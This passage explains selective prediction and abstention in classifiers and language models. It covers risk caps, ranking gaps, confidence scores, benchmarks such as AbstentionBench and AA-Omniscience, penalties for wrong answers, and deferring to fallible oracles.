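A cap on selective risk limits only the average error rate across answered questions. Suppose the assistant answers 900 questions about common drugs and gets 1% wrong, and 100 questions about rare drugs and gets 30% wrong. Its selective risk is 3.9%, which satisfies a cap of 5% despite the high error rate on rare drugs. The average can also rise without any change in the assistant. If rare drugs made up half of the answered questions, the selective risk would be 15.5%.

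Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this second effect on three small open language models. The models answered multiple-choice science questions from school tests, with the risk capped at 10%. The researchers set the thresholds on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, the Qwen model's overall error rate exceeded the cap in 47% of 500 trials, and the Llama model's in 32%. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the cap in any trial. A risk that is below 10% in every group is also below 10% in any mixture of the groups.

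Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which might have produced the effect by itself. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama, so most of the effect is real. The third model, Gemma, ranked its answers so poorly that even separate thresholds failed in 7% to 11% of trials.

Each separate threshold has its own chance of failing. With five groups and a 5% chance for each, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 25%, so the full method of Salem and colleagues divides $\delta$ by the number of groups. It also arranges the groups in a tree, for example all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. The model first compares its confidence with the threshold for the narrowest group that contains the question. If its confidence is too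 low, it moves to the next broader group, and it abstains if it fails every threshold. The broader groups therefore receive mostly questions that failed the narrower thresholds, which are harder than average, so the method sets each broader threshold using only those questions.

When the mix of questions stayed the same, this method never exceeded the cap for Qwen or Llama, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. The error rate on the questions they answered was about 2%, far below the permitted 10%, so the models withheld many answers that the cap would have allowed.

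Even on the unchanged mix, the single threshold exceeded the cap in 11% of the trials for Qwen, when the aim was 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small number of held-out questions, about 586, but the binomial bound is valid for any number. Noise in the test halves' error rates probably explains part of the excess. The procedure also picks the most permissive of 100 thresholds without the correction for repeated tries that Geifman and El-Yaniv make.

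A group threshold helps only if confidence ranks the cases correctly within the group. Rabanser's thesis describes image classifiers whose confidence failed to do this. One category was rare in the training data, and the training procedure added noise to limit what the finished model revealed about any single image. Without the noise, the classifiers ranked their right answers on the rare category above their wrong ones. With strong noise and very few examples, they often ranked the wrong answers higher, so raising the threshold would remove the right answers first.

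### The gap to perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set out to explain why real classifiers fall short of perfect ordering. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, its accuracy at coverage $c$ with perfect ordering would be

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

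The selective-classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is this figure minus the accuracy the classifier actually achieves at the same coverage. It is the last column of the table of drug pairs, and its average over all levels of coverage is the excess area. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{noise}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

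| Term | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input does not settle the right answer | Cleaner or repeated labels, where the labels are at fault |
| Approximation | The classifier errs more often than the best possible one | A larger model, or training on a stronger model's outputs |
| Ranking | Confidence puts the cases in the wrong order | Scores that use more information about each case |
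| Statistics | A limited sample gives imprecise estimates | More held-out data (four times as much halves the term) |
| Remainder | Imperfect training, or data that have changed | Better training, or adapting the model to the new data |

The drug pairs show how large a gap noise alone can produce. If the ten confidences are the true probabilities of being right, the assistant ranks its cases as well as anyone could. Its six most confident answers have an average probability of 0.81. Perfect ordering at 60% coverage would give an accuracy of 1, so the expected gap is 0.19. No selector can close this gap, because that would require knowing how individual patients will react. If the assistant swaps its confidences for cases 1 and 8, whose true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, the average over the six cases it answers falls to 0.74. This extra loss of 0.07 is the ranking term.

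However, the terms overlap, so they can't be read as shares of the gap. After the swap, the gap is 0.26. The noise term is also 0.26, because it measures the uncertainty of whichever cases the assistant answers, and adding the ranking term brings the bound to 0.33. In general, the noise and approximation terms already add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap can't exceed. (Here the approximation term is the classifier's excess error over the best possible classifier. The formula printed in the paper would penalise some answers that are the best available.) Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. The decomposition works better as a list of causes to test than as a measure of how much each cause contributes.

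The experiments tested the causes one at a time, first on artificial data. Each point belonged to one of two interlocking crescents, which could be blurred into each other by a controlled amount. More blur lowered the accuracy at every coverage, and a simple linear classifier left a larger gap than a small neural network. Photographs gave similar results. Larger networks had smaller gaps, and the gap was widest on images that human labellers had disagreed about.

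For language models, Rabanser and Papernot compared the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma on school science questions and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The larger model was more accurate on MMLU, at 74.5% compared with 59.6%. Its excess area was also smaller, at 0.082 compared with 0.107 on MMLU and 0.091 compared with 0.114 on the science questions. For the smaller model, the excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed on them, so difficulty probably accounts for some of it.

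### Why rescaling cannot repair the ranking

Many calibration methods replace each confidence $s$ with $\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi$ is an increasing function fitted to held-out data. Like halving, this keeps the order of the cases, so the same errors remain among the most confident 60%, or any other share, and the gap does not change. Some methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a range of confidences the same new value, so the selector can only choose among them at random.

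The most common method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. A network converts its raw scores for each category into probabilities, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by a number $T$ before this conversion. With three or more categories, this can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. With $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but with $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Such swaps happen only when the scores are closely matched, and they had little effect in the experiments.

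The figures below, from Paper Notes' online summary of the paper, are for a small network on the 100-category photographs.

| Method | Calibration error | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| Highest category probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely reduced the excess area. Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain labels during training, did a little better on the ranking. The ensemble averages five networks trained from different starting points, so a case on which they disagree gets a lower confidence, even if any one of them would have been sure. This changes the ranking, but the ensemble takes five times as much compute to train and run. A better single network helped more than the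 ensemble. A medium-sized one had an excess area of 0.033 with its plain category probability.

To test whether a better ranking is possible, Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal activations. If the second network predicts the errors better than the first one's confidence does, the activations contain information about mistakes that the confidence leaves out. The second network had almost no advantage on the photographs in ten categories, but a clear one on those in 100 categories and on the pictures of cars. Correcting the scale of the confidences could have produced this advantage by itself, but the advantage was also large after temperature scaling, so the ranking must have been flawed too. The second network had little or no advantage over the ensemble on any of the three data sets.

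### When the data change after calibration

The binomial bound assumes that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will be used on. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* notes that most earlier methods make the same assumption. A small change can break the guarantee. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen with one prompt, then asked the same questions with a prompt that called for explicit reasoning. The error rate on answered questions rose to 20.3%, twice the cap. Resetting the threshold with the new prompt brought the error rate down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A third prompt, in formal academic language, made hardly any difference.

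Changes in the inputs can also make the ranking worse, and a new threshold can't fix that. Rabanser and Papernot rotated, stretched and moved their artificial crescents, corrupted photographs with blur, noise and simulated weather, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap widened in all these experiments, and for the photographs it widened further with more severe corruption. The classifiers made more errors, and their confidence scores were also worse at separating those errors from correct answers.

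Heng and Soh look for a score that holds up better under such changes. They treat selection as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test accepts an answer when the ratio of the two is high enough. Among all selectors that reject the same share of right answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives

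$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}=\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ratio ranks cases in the same order as the true probability of being right. The ideal selector is therefore the one Chow's rule already describes. Heng and Soh add a way to estimate the ratio without relying on the classifier's own probabilities.

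One method records the classifier's internal features for each training example and divides the examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A new input scores high if its features are close to the first set and far from the second. One version of the score summarises each set by its averages and spread. The other uses the distances to the nearest examples in each set. If the nearest right examples are at a distance of 2 and the nearest wrong ones at 4, the score is $\ln 4-\ln 2\approx 0.69$. In tests on images and text, these scores consistently beat existing selectors when the inputs changed but the categories did not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats has to recognise paintings of cats. The best results came from adding the difference between the classifier's two highest raw scores to these scores.

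The method requires access to the model's internal features, which users of a commercial chatbot usually don't have. It also needs enough training examples that the model gets wrong, and a large network may get very few wrong. With 50,000 training images in 100 categories, a training accuracy of 99.9% leaves 50 mistakes, or one for every two categories on average. The proof that the score based on averages is optimal assumes that the features follow bell-shaped distributions, and the proof for the score based on distances needs the number of examples in both sets to grow without limit. Neither proof covers a change in the data, because the densities come from the old data. If new inputs cause errors in regions where the classifier used to be reliable, the score will still be high there.

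A better ranking also doesn't determine where to put the threshold. The scores are not probabilities, so choosing a threshold to suit a fee or a cap on risk still requires labelled cases from the new setting. Salem and colleagues measured how many Llama needed when the new setting was school science questions. A threshold carried over from a harder set of exam questions let the model answer 29% of the science questions. With only 25 labelled science questions to set the threshold, none met the 10% cap on risk with enough certainty, so the model answered nothing. With 50 it answered 28%, with 100 it answered 56%, and with 500 it answered 70%, about as many as when the data had not changed.

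## How language models abstain without search

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, but a language model writes free text, so the same answer can be worded in many ways. If asked whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin may take ibuprofen, a model might write "No", "Avoid the combination" or "These two don't go together", which all give the same advice. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, the words and pieces of words it writes in sequence, so a selector needs a way to turn these probabilities into a single confidence score for the reply's meaning.

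### Confidence in an answer with many wordings

Suppose the model gives those three replies probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, and "Yes" a probability of 0.20. Its confidence that the patient should avoid ibuprofen is then 0.80, but its most likely reply has a probability of only 0.30. A selector that used 0.30 would abstain at almost any sensible threshold. Longer replies also tend to have lower probabilities, because a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, although each token was a fairly safe choice. The simplest score averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which corrects for length but is still based on only one wording.

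Sampling deals with the wording. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a second model groups the replies by meaning. If $q_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k.$$

Eight replies against the combination and two in favour give an entropy of 0.50. Ten replies that split evenly among five different answers give 1.61, and ten that agree give zero. The method costs several answers per question. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

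One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the small open models that Moon (2026) tested in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* almost always gave figures near the top of the scale. Another method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and compares the probabilities of those two words as the next token. The result is not a calibrated probability either. With thresholds of 65% and 85% on the raw score, the model that Terven and colleagues used answered 71% of a set of trivia questions and got 36% of those wrong. After they rescaled the score on 500 labelled questions, it answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong.

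The last source is the model's internal activations. A probe, like the second network that Rabanser and Papernot trained, learns to predict from these activations whether an answer is right. It adds little computation per question but requires access to the model's internals.

The choice of score matters a great deal. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on three open models and three sets of factual questions. When each score was used to withhold the same number of answers, 59% of those withheld using average token probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy. Probes did well most consistently, although semantic entropy beat them for one model on two of the three sets.

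### Questions with no answer to find

All these scores estimate whether an answer is right, so they assume that a right answer exists. If a model can't determine whether two drugs interact, a pharmacist may be able to, and consulting one would help. Nobody knows whether a drug that went on sale last month will turn out to cause cancer in thirty years, so no oracle can help there. Other questions are flawed. One question in *AbstentionBench* is how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. A model that silently assumes a 20-kilogram dog may output 100 mg in every sample, and its semantic entropy will be zero.

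The benchmark sorts its unanswerable questions into six kinds. The last column of the table adds what would help in each case.

| Kind | Why the model should not simply answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | Saying that nobody knows |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | A current source |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a personal viewpoint | Setting out the different views |
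| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Correcting the assumption |
| Underspecified context | The case lacks a necessary detail | Asking for the detail |
| Underspecified intent | The question could mean several things | Asking what the user means |

Stale questions are the only ones where the model clearly lacks knowledge that someone else has. A bare "I don't know" would be a poor reply to most of the others, and the benchmark also counts asking for clarification or warning about the premise as abstention.

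AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which the researchers made by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Several generations of newer models have since replaced these three, so the results describe the field in mid-2025.

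Models nearly always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Often their reasoning included expressions of doubt, but their final answers invented the missing detail. Allowing them to reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable problems but generally lowered abstention further. The small model used to grade the replies matched human labels 88% of the time, so minor differences between models mean little, but grading errors are less likely to explain a 24% drop.

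One likely cause is the reward in reasoning training, which is given for correct answers that a program can check. In a separate series of models whose developers published each stage of training, the stage that used such rewards also reduced abstention.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made a general argument about rewards of this kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It begins with a model that has only learned to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it has not seen. By an argument that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how much the data leave out. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, the model will get roughly 20% or more of birthdays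 wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give developers no reason to do so. A right answer scores one point, and a wrong or missing answer scores nothing, so some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so guessing one scores about 0.003 points on average, while abstaining scores none. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave a little, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

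The results of two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions show how much the grading matters. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports the shares of right, wrong and missing answers. The last column subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
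|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than o4-mini, but o4-mini gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The difference in accuracy comes from o4-mini's guessing. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.2%.

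The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with confidence $p$ gains by answering if

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering pay only above a confidence of $t$, set the right-hand side equal to $t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold.) These penalties express Chow's rule on a different scale. The drug assistant without an oracle has a threshold of 0.75, so the matching exam penalty would be three points per error.

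School exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty and that the main benchmarks should adopt it, because a separate test for false answers has little influence when many others reward guessing. If the penalty is hidden, models that abstain more score better when it is high, and models that guess more score better when it is low. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do well in both cases by changing how confident it must be to answer.

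The argument shows that a developer who maximises accuracy has no reason to teach a model to abstain, but it doesn't measure how many of a real model's errors come from this incentive. Users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Even a model that followed stated penalties perfectly would therefore have to estimate the stakes of an ordinary question.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

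In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher.

They also tried a correction in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score under ordinary grading from 0.71 to 0.61, because the model withheld some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the correction. With a stated penalty of 1, the same correction raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

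Small open models abstain less often when the stated threshold rises, though they should abstain more often. In November 2026, Moon published tests of 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average, and on 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

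Moon also checked individual questions, because an average could hide sensible changes there. A model whose confidence stays fixed can't decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. One version made this kind of inconsistent choice on 40% of the questions, although the average was 13.5%. With the "I abstain" line, the choices were nearly consistent, but only because the models declined almost everything.

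These models might have followed the rule but misjudged their own chances of being right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct. At a stated probability of 70%, a model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. A gradual response also scores well below 1, but 0.04 is low even for a gradual response. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

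A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has responded to the stated penalty for an error. These small models reacted mainly to the wording. The results may not apply to systems released late in 2026, because the leading models did react to the threshold and Moon's largest model had 32 billion parameters.

### Accuracy and abstention in current models

The company Artificial Analysis tests new models as they appear, and its benchmark AA-Omniscience includes a penalty for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no search or other tools, and the prompt told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. If $c$, $i$, $p$ and $a$ are the shares of correct, incorrect, partly correct and missing answers, the two main measures are

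$$\text{net score}=100\,(c-i),\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{i+p+a}.$$

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, whereas the selective risk is the share of wrong answers among all the answers given.

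When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best score was 4.8. Scores have risen sharply since. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removed the questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score on 1 November 2026, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46.

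Subtracting these two numbers gives the share of questions that Fable 5.1 got wrong, 68 − 46 = 22%. The model gave no right answer to 32% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was about 22/32, or 69%. It attempted at least 90% of the questions and got up to 24% of those attempts wrong.

Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. Its accuracy $c$ therefore satisfies $c-0.11(1-c)=0.54$, which gives 59% right and 4.6% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but made about a fifth as many errors. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 48%.

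Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. The table shows how the same answers score under other penalties, assuming the models would not change their behaviour.

| Penalty for an error | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

The two models score equally at a penalty of about 0.54 (a threshold of 0.35). Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who wants as many right answers as possible and can easily check them, and Carbon is better for someone who will act on the answers unchecked. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which overtook Carbon on a broader index of ability, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

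Accuracy and abstention can vary separately because accuracy depends mostly on how many facts a model has learned, while the hallucination rate depends on what the model does when it doesn't know a fact. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In June 2026, on the older version of the test, a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded, at 1%. Guessing raises both accuracy and the hallucination rate, because some guesses are right and the rest are wrong.

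A net score can also improve while the hallucination rate rises. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A model that went from 50% right and 18% wrong to 59% right and 20% wrong would show roughly these changes.

A model can have a high hallucination rate without being overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 90 questions out of 100 and is 76% sure of each answer. It will get about 68 right and 22 wrong, like Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, withholding any of those answers would lower its expected score. To tell overconfidence from a low threshold for answering, one would need to know the model's confidence in each answer.

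### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer who wants more abstention can train the model to say that it doesn't know, or leave the model alone and withhold its less confident answers. The two approaches should be compared at equal coverage, which is the share of questions answered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

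One comparison tested filters against TruthRL, a method that trains a model by trial and error with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. At the coverage that TruthRL produced, it had an average selective risk of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for a semantic-entropy filter on the original model. Training seems to work better than filtering, but it may have improved the answers as well as the decisions about when to abstain.

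To separate the two effects, let $r_0$ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and $c$ the coverage. The selective risk is then

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrects, minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, as a share of the questions answered. Of the questions the trained model declines to answer, $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share that the original model would have answered incorrectly.

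Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects 8 answers and spoils 3, which leaves 35 wrong. The trained model withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, so 11 of the 70 answers it gives are wrong, a risk of 15.7%. A filter on the original model can't correct answers. If it also withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, a risk of 22.9%. The two are equally good at choosing what to withhold, so the whole difference comes from the net 5 errors that training removed.

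The measurements closely matched this pattern. On average, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer and 84.6% of those that the semantic-entropy filter declined. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and then filtered their answers with a probe. At equal coverage, the selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was 5 points; TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The filter beat two other methods of training abstention by 8 and 9 points. The accuracy training gave abstentions the same reward as errors, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise. This did no harm here because a separate filter decided which answers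 to release. However, the training weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, so the researchers had to train the probe using the newly trained model.

A filter is also much easier to adjust, because its owner can change the threshold at any time, whereas training largely fixes how readily a model abstains. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Moon trained a model on questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which should make it answer more often, it answered 17% of questions, compared with 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon also asked it to keep the reply to a few words.

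Terven and colleagues give one reason a model may not learn the threshold $t$ from rewards. Their reward was $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The training algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average reward of other replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, raising $t$ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every reward by 0.20, so the differences stay the same. The model learns about the threshold only from questions where it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

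Their experiments used Qwen3-14B. They trained a copy of the model as a separate selector, on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong, and compared it with four versions trained to abstain. One of those versions answered 31.0% of the trivia questions and got 25.7% of its answers wrong. The selector had an error rate of 14.5% at almost the same coverage, 30.9%. The filter that used the rescaled P(True) score had a higher error rate than the selector, at lower coverage. The comparison with the four trained versions is not quite fair, since the selector learned from 2,000 questions and they learned from 504. Their results varied so much between runs that none of the four was a clear improvement on another.

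The selector did much worse on a second set of questions, taken from real Google searches. Still calibrated on the trivia questions, it answered 9.5% of the new questions and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored lower than always abstaining. Some of these errors were correct answers that the automatic grader rejected for their unexpected wording, but the score was still slightly negative after a partial review by hand. In Moon, a filter calibrated on trivia questions and applied to questions about less well-known subjects also did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75.

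Filters of this kind work only on finished answers. A model that could judge the question beforehand would save the effort of answering it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide in advance whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. The training labels came from having each model attempt every problem five times. Training a model to imitate these labels directly often ruined its ability to solve the problems. On average, the models kept only a third of their performance in mathematics and a fifth in science, so many of the labels were no longer accurate for the trained models.

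Rewarding correct decisions, by contrast, preserved almost all of the models' ability. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.80 on mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights both decisions equally. Checking whether five finished answers agreed scored 0.78, and the best untrained method that used only the question scored 0.57.

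## When the oracle can be wrong

Deferring to an oracle that makes mistakes costs more than the fee, because the patient may still get a wrong answer. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the assistant's own answer to case $x$ is right, and $q(x)$ the probability that the oracle's answer to the same case is right. Answering has an expected loss of $1-p(x)$, and deferring has an expected loss of $1-q(x)+c$. The assistant should therefore defer when

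$$1-p(x)>1-q(x)+c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q(x)-p(x)>c.$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule has a lower expected loss. With a perfect oracle, $q(x)$ is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's.

Suppose the oracle errs on 8% of pairs like the one in the drug example. Deferring now costs 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, while answering still costs 0.15. So the assistant should answer this pair itself, though it would have deferred to a perfect oracle.

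Abstention also becomes useful again. Leaving the question open incurs a loss of 0.25, and deferring has a higher expected loss once the oracle's error probability exceeds 0.15. If the assistant is also less than 75% sure of its own answer, leaving the question open is the best choice.

If the oracle is equally reliable on every case, its error rate adds to the fee, so an error rate of 8% lowers the assistant's threshold from 0.90 to 0.82. On the ten drug pairs, the assistant then answers three and defers on seven, for an expected loss of 0.28 + 1.26 = 1.54, compared to 0.93 with a perfect oracle. If it ignored the oracle's errors and kept the threshold at 0.90, its expected loss would be only 0.03 higher.

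### Why the oracle's average accuracy is not enough

Ignoring the oracle's errors does more harm when they fall on the cases the assistant finds hard. In an invented example, 80% of drug pairs contain only common drugs and 20% include a rare one. The oracle is always right about the common pairs and wrong about 40% of the pairs with a rare drug, so its average error rate is again 8%.

| | Common drugs (80% of pairs) | Rare drugs (20% of pairs) |
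|---|---|---|
| Assistant's error probability | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Oracle's error probability | 0 | 0.40 |
| Loss from answering | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Loss from deferring | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Loss from abstaining | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An assistant that knows only the average estimates the expected loss from deferring at 0.18 for every pair. It therefore answers the common pairs and defers on the rare ones, for an expected loss of 0.196 per pair. Answering every pair would lower the loss to 0.166. The best policy is to defer on the common pairs, even though the assistant is more confident there, and abstain on the rare ones, for a loss of 0.13.

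Madras and colleagues give a similar medical example. A model that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the diagnosis itself despite its uncertainty. It should defer more readily on illnesses that the doctor knows well.

A confidence threshold is still as good as any rule if $p(x)$ and $p(x)-q(x)$ rank the cases in the same order. An oracle with a constant error rate meets this condition, and Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence alone does very well in many ordinary classification tasks. A confidence threshold can fail when the oracle is a specialist, as in the table, or when neither the model nor the oracle can settle the hard cases, so paying the fee doesn't improve the answers.

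One remedy is to train a small additional model on labelled cases that include both the assistant's and the oracle's answers. Each case gets a target of +1 if only the oracle was right, −1 if only the assistant was right, and 0 otherwise. The average target for cases like $x$ is $q(x)-p(x)$, so the assistant can compare the model's prediction directly with the fee. In experiments by Jitkrittum and colleagues, rules trained in this general way could do much better than confidence-based rules when the oracle was a specialist, when labels were noisy, and when the data had changed since training.

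### Models that fail on the same questions

When one language model consults another, the two often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate model is therefore likely to give a less independent second opinion.

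The rule depends on a slightly different quantity, which is how often the oracle fails on the questions where the model fails. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. This affects human forecasters too, but the human figures come from other questions, so the comparison is rough.

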